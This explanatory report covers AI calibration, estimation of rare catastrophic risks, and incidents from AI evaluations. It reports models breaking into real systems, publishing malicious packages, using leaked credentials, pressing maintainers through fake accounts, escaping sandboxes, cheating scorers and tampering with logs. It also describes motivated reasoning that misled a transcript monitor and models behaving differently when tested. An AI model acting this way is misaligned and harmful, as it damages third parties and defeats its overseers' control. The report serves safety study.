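| Model | Maths: accuracy | Maths: calibration error | Maths: AUROC | Facts: accuracy | Facts: calibration error | Facts: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 6% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B trained for calibration | 40% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 6% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
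| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 44% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

On maths, the small model became much better than GPT-5 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, although it solved far fewer problems. Ordinary training on the same problems raised its accuracy to 36% but left its calibration error at 0.56, so most of the gain in calibration came from the new reward. Learning to express doubt did not reduce the model's accuracy.

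The skill only partly carried over to factual questions. Discrimination improved considerably, even though the model knew no more facts than before. But a calibration error of 0.46 at 6% accuracy suggests that the model was still assigning its answers, on average, roughly a 50% chance of being right when nearly all of them were wrong. Its confidence would still badly mislead a user. Wu and colleagues describe the small model's calibration as comparable to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the two errors are almost equal.

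Another version of the method shows why it isn't enough to test a model's calibration only in the subject it was trained on. This version took its confidence from the critic, a second network that predicts during training whether an answer will earn a reward. Its calibration error was 0.06 on the maths problems, the lowest of any model in the comparison, but 0.67 on SimpleQA, considerably worse than that of the model trained to state its confidence.

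The researchers also trained models to give a confidence for each step of a solution, which could help a reviewer find the weak point in a long argument. They had labels only for the final result, so they had to combine the step confidences into one figure. If the confidences are multiplied, ten steps at 80% each give 11% for the whole solution. That is a reasonable figure for a wrong answer, so the model is hardly penalised for being too confident in every step. Using the lowest confidence instead penalises the model for a wrong answer unless it gives at least one step a low confidence. With this rule, the AUROC for individual steps was 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 before training.

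All these rewards depend on knowing whether the answer was right. Developers would therefore have to rely on calibration carrying over from other subjects for judgements such as whether a new AI system is safe. Wu and colleagues measured this transfer from maths problems to short factual questions, which also have a single answer that anyone can look up, and much of the overconfidence remained.

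## Does calibration on ordinary questions hold for rare disasters?

Nobody has shown that calibration on ordinary questions holds for rare disasters. An AI system's record on ordinary questions can show whether it is well calibrated on questions of that kind. But a decision that risks a catastrophe may depend on whether the chance of one is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and that record is almost no evidence of how accurately the system estimates such small probabilities.

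### How small the chance has to be

Suppose an AI agent that runs a large dam could skip a safety inspection. This would save $1 million, but if the dam then failed, the loss would be $100 billion. If B is the benefit, L is the loss and p is the chance that skipping the inspection leads to disaster, skipping it is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average. This is positive only if:

p < B / (B + L)

Here the loss is 100,000 times the benefit, so the threshold is about 1 in 100,000.

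| True chance of disaster | Average result of skipping the inspection |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | Gain of $0.9 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | About zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | Loss of $9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | Loss of $99 million |

An agent that believes the chance of a disaster is 1 in a million when it is 1 in 10,000 is wrong by only a hundredth of a percentage point. But that error would lead it to skip the inspection, at an average loss of $9 million. If the possible gain and loss were equal, the threshold would be 50%, and an error this small would hardly ever change the decision.

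### Errors that average scores hide

Suppose a system makes 10,000 forecasts, of which 9,990 are perfectly calibrated. The other ten put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% when the true chance is 10%. These ten errors raise the expected calibration error by about 0.0001 (10/10,000 × 0.099), a thousandth of the error that Wu and colleagues measured for GPT-5 on short factual questions. The average Brier score worsens by only about 0.00001.

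A tester might not see even that much, because there is a 35% chance that none of the ten disasters happens, which would make the ten forecasts look excellent. And if the tester sorts forecasts into ten bins of equal width, these ten share a bin with all the other forecasts below 10%, where small errors in the other direction can cancel out the errors in these ten.

Overestimates of small risks are hard to detect too. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better Brier score. This figure assumes that the two forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, luck would affect their scores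 in nearly the same way, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, which is still hundreds of times more than a forecasting contest usually has.

Another common score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, penalizes underestimates much more heavily. Someone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this encourages forecasters to choose the high end of their range. Overestimating would usually be the safer mistake for an agent deciding whether to risk a disaster, but the score can't reveal an underestimate until a disaster has happened.

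### How many trials it takes

Testers could ignore the forecasts and count failures. If each trial has a chance p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, testers need that chance to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/p trials without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Time at one trial a day |
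|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 82 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 820 years |

A single failure raises the second figure to about 47,000 trials.

A thousand copies of a software agent could finish 30,000 trials in a month. But the trials must resemble the situations in which a disaster could happen. For most catastrophes they would have to be simulations, and a simulation leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of. Running the same few scenarios thousands of times also adds little evidence, because the agent may handle each one the same way every time.

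When large events are too rare to count, scientists can sometimes extrapolate from small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often huge ones occur. This might work for an AI that causes many small blackouts by misreading sensors, if a large blackout would have the same cause. It wouldn't work for a misaligned AI that behaved well until it was confident it could take control, since there would be no small failures to count.

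Engineers can also estimate the chance of a disaster by splitting it into steps. If a dam fails only when a sensor, an alarm and an operator all fail, and each fails 1% of the time, the chance is 1 in a million. Testers can check each 1% with a few hundred trials. But multiplying the chances is valid only if the failures are independent. If the same AI reads the sensor, runs the alarm and briefs the operator, one false belief could cause all three failures.

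### The chance that the argument is wrong

Since nobody can count enough cases, very small probabilities usually come from an argument or a model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full chance is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

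Suppose the agent at the dam calculates a 1 in a million chance of disaster, but 1% of its calculations of this kind contain a serious flaw. Suppose the chance of disaster when there is a flaw is also 1%. Sound calculations then contribute about 0.000001 to the overall chance of disaster, and flawed ones contribute 0.0001 (0.01 × 0.01). The total is about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the agent's figure and ten times the threshold for skipping the inspection. In the paper's own example, the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw are both 1 in 1,000, which raises a reported chance of 1 in a billion to about 1 in a million.

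Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also examine the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Physicists had estimated a chance below 2 in a billion per year that the collider would create a form of matter that might destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

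That argument turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies through similar natural collisions. But people can only ever observe a history in which their own planet survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Two researchers noticed this five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the gap was harmless, but nobody had known that when the collider started. The same problem would affect any attempt to judge the risk of human extinction from the fact that it hasn't happened yet.

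Some experts have given far smaller figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write a safety analysis of a later collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that the analysis contains a mistake must be vastly larger.

One objection is that a flaw in a risk argument could mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree that this is possible for ordinary probabilities. But when the estimated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause disaster. This reply is less helpful for an AI agent that runs a laboratory or a power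 grid, where plausible mechanisms for disaster are easy to find.

The hardest part is estimating the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that very little is known about what this chance should be for the colliders. If the agent at the dam had put this chance at 0.01% instead of 1%, the total would have been about 1 in 500,000, and skipping the inspection would have been acceptable. The formula therefore shows that the reported figure is too low, but it can't be used to find the right one.

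The chance of a flaw in a risk calculation is easier to measure. If reviewers checked a few hundred of an AI system's past risk calculations and found serious errors in 1% of them, the operators would know not to trust an estimate of one in a million as it stands. This works only for errors that reviewers can recognise, a limit that Bowkis and colleagues stress for safety research.

A second, independent argument can also reduce the danger. An analysis of black holes at the later collider gives three arguments, each needed only if the previous ones fail. The benefit is smaller if the arguments share an assumption, as it is with several safety studies of one AI model. Bengio and colleagues propose a harm limit that lets even an unlikely theory block an action. This addresses part of the same problem, but it assumes that the true theory is among those considered.

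### What forecasting contests cover

The best evidence that calibration carries over to new subjects comes from contests in which AI systems forecast future events. The answers can't be in the training data, and the questions cover a wide range of subjects. In September 2026, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

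Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI systems probably now match "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, on another benchmark. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*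 (2026), de Neufville judges that they are now close.

This is transfer between subjects. The cup had questions on oil prices, limits on data centres and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. In the spring round of the comparison with professionals, typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Metaculus lists pandemics and nuclear risks among the subjects of that round, but every question had to have an answer within months.

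The contests therefore test forecasts on catastrophic subjects much better than they test the very low probabilities typical of catastrophes. Suppose a contest had 300 questions about independent events, each with a true chance of 1 in 10,000. The chance that none of them happened would be 97%, and a bot that put each chance at 1 in a million would probably score slightly better than one that gave the correct figure. Differences between moderate probabilities affect scores much more. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reports that the bot that came second in the cup gave the eventual winner of Colombia's presidential election about a 40% chance, compared with a consensus of about 30%.

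Metaculus instructs its own bots to give a percentage between 0 and 100 and shows the answer format as two digits, which does little to encourage an answer like 0.001%. It also tells them that good forecasters put extra weight on the possibility that nothing changes. This is good advice for most questions, but it doesn't help a bot distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

Forecasting contests also mainly measure how forecasters compare with each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that a forecaster's hit rate means little unless you know how hard the questions were, so the useful comparison is with other forecasters. If people and bots all underestimate the same rare disaster by a factor of ten, their ranking will not show the error.

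Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so competes with the bots, adds in *Not So Fast* that short-term questions limit what one can conclude. It also criticises AI forecasters that stay close to market prices. If part of a bot's skill comes from following markets, it will have less information about disasters that nobody trades on. Companies are nevertheless starting to offer AI forecasts for government policy and insurance, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Insurers in particular need good estimates of rare, large losses.

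Controlled studies that change the subject of the questions are less encouraging than the contests. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the model that was best calibrated on maths was badly calibrated on factual questions. Those questions had ordinary probabilities and known answers. A similar failure would be far harder to notice in a model's estimates of 1 in 10,000 or less.

### Whether to use a single probability

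Some researchers conclude that people should stop relying on single figures for the risk of an AI catastrophe, which are now part of public debate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, who estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go very badly.

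Narayanan and Kapoor consider these estimates guesses because there is no large set of past AI catastrophes to estimate from and no reliable theory to calculate from. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of similar drivers. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median for expert forecasters was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies may find such numbers useful. They object mainly to using them to justify public policy, since governments owe people an explanation for costly restrictions.

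*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes separating what someone knows from what they don't. If you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. But only one side in six definitely has a star, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6, and the gap between the two is ignorance.

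An expert on AI risk could likewise divide their judgement into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the first by the sum of the first two. The same 25% can then describe very different states of knowledge:

| Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
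| 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% | 99.7% |

The second expert knows almost nothing, so a government that heard only "25%" would miss the strongest reason to pay for more research. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe.

The extra numbers are also guesses, and combining them is awkward. When one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain, their combined Belief is 32% if the rest of each judgement is ignorance. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn acknowledges that the rules give different and sometimes strange results.

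The extra numbers also don't determine what the agent should do. The agent at the dam could skip the inspection if the Plausibility of disaster were below 1 in 100,000, and inspect if the Belief were above that. But for almost any unfamiliar action, ignorance alone would put the Plausibility above the threshold. The agent would then have to ask a person, who would face the same choice.

This is why defenders of stating probabilities reply that decisions imply one anyway. Given these costs, an operator who wants to minimise the average loss and lets the agent skip the inspection is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 1 in 100,000. Refusing to state a number doesn't avoid that judgement and makes it harder for others to question. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, where Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, Aryeh Englander pointed out that if nobody can say how large the risk is, nobody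 can confidently say that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either.

The reply is convincing, but people can often make a decision knowing only which side of the threshold the risk is on. Lohn cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. If a project carried a risk in that range and its possible loss were 100,000 times its benefit, the threshold would be about 0.001%, and both groups should reject the project. If the loss were only 100 times the benefit, the threshold would be about 1%, and the groups would have to settle their disagreement before deciding.

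## Do capable agents notice when they are mistaken about their situation?

Capable agents often fail to notice when they are mistaken about their situation. In 2026, several Claude models that were supposed to attack simulated computer systems attacked real ones, and most of them carried on after seeing good evidence that the systems were real. Researchers replayed parts of these runs with altered evidence and found that mistaking the systems for simulations explained some of the models' behaviour, but not all of it.

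### Three break-ins during tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude entered the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. Each of the six was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to find a secret piece of data on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises.

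Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, accounted for four of the six runs. The model's fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company. When the model failed to find the flag in the exercise, it discovered the company's website and broke in. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

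Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get into its database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". But it didn't recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the websites' identities, and the year on the computers was 2026. It took both as signs that someone had staged the environment.

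The third model, an internal research model newer than the other two, lost its target when the exercise shut down automatically. It searched for the target elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system. It later recognised that the company was real, and it stopped.

### How the false belief survived

The models got their false premise from a source they had good reason to trust, and in most such exercises it would have been true. Good calibration alone would not have helped. Suppose one exercise in 10,000 is connected to the internet by mistake. If a model is 99.99% confident each time that it is offline, it is perfectly calibrated, but it is just as confident in the one exercise where it can do real damage. It also needs discrimination, meaning that its confidence drops when the evidence looks different.

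Anthropic points out in its September assessment of the incidents that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. The mistake about the date probably also comes from training, since a model learns what year it is from text that ends months before anyone uses it. In one of Anthropic's later simulations, a model argued that the dates it saw must be fake because the real year was 2025. Looking up the date wouldn't correct such a model, because it would treat the answer as fake too.

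Mythos 5 also explained away new evidence piece by piece. Suppose an agent starts 95% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, the ten signs together should raise the probability that the internet is real from 5% to 98%, but a single sign raises it only to about 10%. An agent that considers each sign separately, decides that a simulation is still more likely, and goes back to 95% before the next one will never change its mind.

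The real run was similar. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of computer output from the run in isolation, and they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly interpreted new evidence as coming from a real system only three times, about 1% of the time. When security scanners installed its package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

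This is partly excusable, because designers do put realistic details into such exercises. But the model's doubts faded as the run went on. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package more than 1,000 actions later, it almost never did.

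### Whether the belief drove the attack

If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that it was real should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by adding text to the transcript and letting the model continue.

| Text added | What Mythos 5 did next |
|---|---|
| None | Left the exercise's boundaries in about 45% of replays |
| Strong hints that the internet was real | Wrote that it might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, and still left the boundaries in about 45% |
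| A plain statement that a host was live on the public internet | Never published the package by its original route, but looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% |
| An instruction to touch only the systems named in the task | Stopped in 90% |
| The same instruction, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |

The hints changed what the model wrote about its situation but not what it did. It may have written that the internet might be real while still thinking this unlikely, but the attack would have been reckless even then. At one point in the transcript, Anthropic asked how likely it was that the target was real, and Mythos 5 answered 5%. If harming a real company is 1,000 times as bad as winning the exercise is good, then under the rule in the previous section the model should stop at any probability above about 0.1%.

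When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 why it was going ahead at 5%, the model lowered its estimate to 1% or 2% at most, although the question contained no new evidence about the target. In 56% of such exchanges, it withdrew its earlier admission and insisted that there was no risk. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. It was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when the question was described as a private note, doing so in 27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise.

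Anthropic also used a tool that translates Mythos 5's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the tool's output included a sign that the environment was real. The tool's output can be false, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

The stated belief also misled an AI monitor that reads transcripts for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A check on a model is much less useful if it relies on the model's own account of its situation.

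### Two other kinds of mistake

Opus 4.7 correctly thought its target was real but mistakenly thought it had permission to attack. When Anthropic asked it to divide its confidence among three explanations, it gave an average of 47% to a real company that had agreed to take part and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. It kept attacking, and in replays it questioned its permission only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission, it always acknowledged that it had none.

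In replays, Opus 4.7 acted on the real site 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, but a notice on the site forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and a stronger note from the operator cut it to zero. So this model would have benefited little from a more accurate picture of the internet, and instead needed to check whether it was allowed to act on the site.

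The research model ran tests and reasoned at length about whether the internet was real, then wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica. It interpreted 31% of the evidence from this period as pointing to a real internet, while a separate copy that saw the same pieces one at a time interpreted 66% that way. The model reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of replays, so the error was not a random slip.

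The agent's decision to stop looks more like luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the agent recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

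Anthropic got a much larger effect by adding a command that let the model end the exercise without penalty if the environment was broken. In replays that started where the target disappeared, the model used the command every time within four turns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused the fourth incident that Anthropic found in August. It had tried eight times to give up on an impossible exercise, but a fault kept the exercise running, and the model then broke into a stranger's computer. An agent that can't stop has a strong reason to conclude that it may attack some remaining target.

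### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had done what the exercise asked while believing something false that Anthropic had told them. It noted that only the newest model had stopped, which was consistent with the idea that more advanced models respond better, but warned that these were three isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

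The warning was justified. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified two alignment failures in addition to the operational one: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

Anthropic then compared its models in two simulated exercises. In one, the only solution lay outside the permitted area, and the researchers counted the runs in which a model took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system. The other used ordinary programming tasks that a model couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

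| Model | Severely harmful action | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The second column gives some evidence that newer models behave better. The first shows improvement only since Mythos 5, and three older, weaker models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) had lower rates of harm than Opus 5. The rates are probably overestimates, because another AI was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models that acted harmfully also said, correctly this time, that something in their surroundings was fake.

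Training decisions seem to explain part of Mythos 5's record. During development, Anthropic dropped some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers dropping them a mistake. A version trained on more of these exercises scored 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

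Most of this evidence comes from the company whose models caused the damage. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff, but does not seem to have published its findings yet. METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research is separate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### The British incident

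Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in a separate case, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute had deliberately switched internet access on, so an accidental connection can't explain these actions. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed.

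Mythos 5 came close to the truth during the test. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it reasoned that it was probably in 2026 and that GitHub, which hosts the project, was real. But it then seems to have decided that the developers were part of the test.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test for the institute. It found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't lower its rate of attack. It adds that whenever the model reasoned invalidly, it concluded that the targets were simulated. Honest confusion should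 produce some mistakes in each direction, so this is good evidence that the model's wish to continue shaped its belief.

The problem was worst in Mythos 5. When Anthropic replayed the run from one decision point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar reasoning in models from other companies.

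### The Hugging Face break-in

False belief explains much less of what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. They used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of a sealed test environment, then broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to be isolated coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

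Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. To do this, they had to understand fairly accurately how the test worked. Telling them that Hugging Face was a real company would not have removed their reason to cheat.

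Anthropic's simulations suggest the same thing. None of its eight production models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but a model it had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the real event, which was too little time to establish what each agent believed.

### The school strike in Minab

Outdated information may also have contributed to a far deadlier mistake. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI, and warnings that were ignored. The US military was using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, which says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

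The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Nobody outside the investigation can yet say whether an AI system misjudged the target, passed on an old error from a database, or made no difference.

### Telling tests from real use

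The Claude models mistook real systems for a test. Developers also worry about models that correctly recognise a test and behave better because of it. Both problems depend on how well a model can tell a test from a real situation.

Current models can fail to recognize a well-made test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents would sabotage safety research in simulated work at an AI company. None of the models could reliably tell the resulting transcripts from records of real use.

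The evidence on whether more capable models are better at noticing such mistakes is thin and mixed. UK AISI warns that models increasingly recognise tests, so its own results need cautious reading. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 Preview remarked less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it was being tested, according to Nexairi's summary of Souly's study. When Anthropic asked its models whether the systems in two sets of transcripts were real, Mythos 5.1 answered correctly most often, 65% of the time for the Mythos 5 transcripts and 79% for the research-model transcripts. Mythos 5 was among the worst, although it is a much stronger model than most of the others.

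A model that recognises when it is acting on real systems can hold back where its actions would do damage. The same skill makes tests harder to interpret, because the model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose two hypothetical models each recognise 90% of tests and mistake 5% of real situations for tests. If one behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, and the other is reckless only then, tests will make the first look safer than it is and the second more dangerous.

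| | Harmful when it thinks it is in a test | Harmful when it thinks the situation is real | Harm seen in tests | Harm in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well behaved in tests | 0% | 20% | 2% | 19% |
| Reckless in tests | 30% | 1% | 27% | 2.5% |

Testers would release the first model and hold back the second, although the first does nearly eight times as much harm in real use. Mythos 5 resembles the second model in some ways, but its record shows why a developer shouldn't dismiss harm in a simulation. A model that allows itself anything in a simulation has a reason to conclude it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says nothing is real.

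XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the apparent improvement in newer models comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. In its March review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had already asked for a deeper investigation of how models respond to being tested.

Developers can make safety depend less on whether a model understands its situation correctly. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims that the model has no access. An instruction still applies if the model finds an open connection and learns that such a claim is false. This is only a partial remedy, since the instruction in Mythos 5's replays lost more than half of its effect within three turns.

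## Do people check AI less as it makes fewer errors?

People often check an AI system less, or accept more of its mistakes, when it has been right more often. Whether this outweighs the gain in accuracy depends on how much less they check, because the errors that do harm are mostly the ones nobody catches:

Errors that get through = error rate × share of errors not caught

| Error rate | Share of errors people catch | Errors that get through |
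|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% |
| 2% | 40% | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

Suppose an AI system is wrong 10% of the time and people catch 90% of its errors, so 1% of its answers are errors that get through. If the error rate falls to 2%, fewer errors get through only if people still catch more than half of them. If it falls below 1%, fewer get through even if nobody checks.

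The formula counts errors but not the harm each one does. Suppose an upgrade halves the errors that get through, from 1% to 0.5%. If the operators then trust the system with decisions in which a mistake does ten times as much harm, the expected harm per decision rises fivefold.

### Why people might catch fewer errors

People can catch a smaller share of errors without becoming less careful. Suppose a system makes ten errors in 100 outputs, and people catch all eight obvious ones and one of the two subtle ones. They catch 90% and miss one. If a better system makes only the two subtle errors, people catch 50% and still miss one, because the upgrade removed only errors they would have caught anyway. Bowkis and colleagues expect something similar in AI safety research.

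People also have less reason to check a more accurate system. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy an employer observes, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI improves. Suppose checking an output always reveals any error and takes effort that a worker values at 10 cents. If the employer pays a bonus for each correct result, the bonus that makes checking worthwhile is at least $1 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $5 when it is wrong 2% of the time, and $100 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

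People who are willing to check AI can still miss its errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets. They may also lose the ability to recognise mistakes, because a reliable AI gives them few to learn from. In a model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), radiologists must read more than 90% of cases without decisive help from AI to keep their ability to work alone. The figure falls to about two-thirds if checking a correct result teaches them half as much as diagnosing a failure. Both figures depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured them in a hospital.

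### Automation bias in aviation and medicine

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

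*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. In the study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The study shows how wrong suggestions affect readers, but not how often they do so in practice, because 30% is a high error rate for a medical product.

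### Experiments that vary the AI's record

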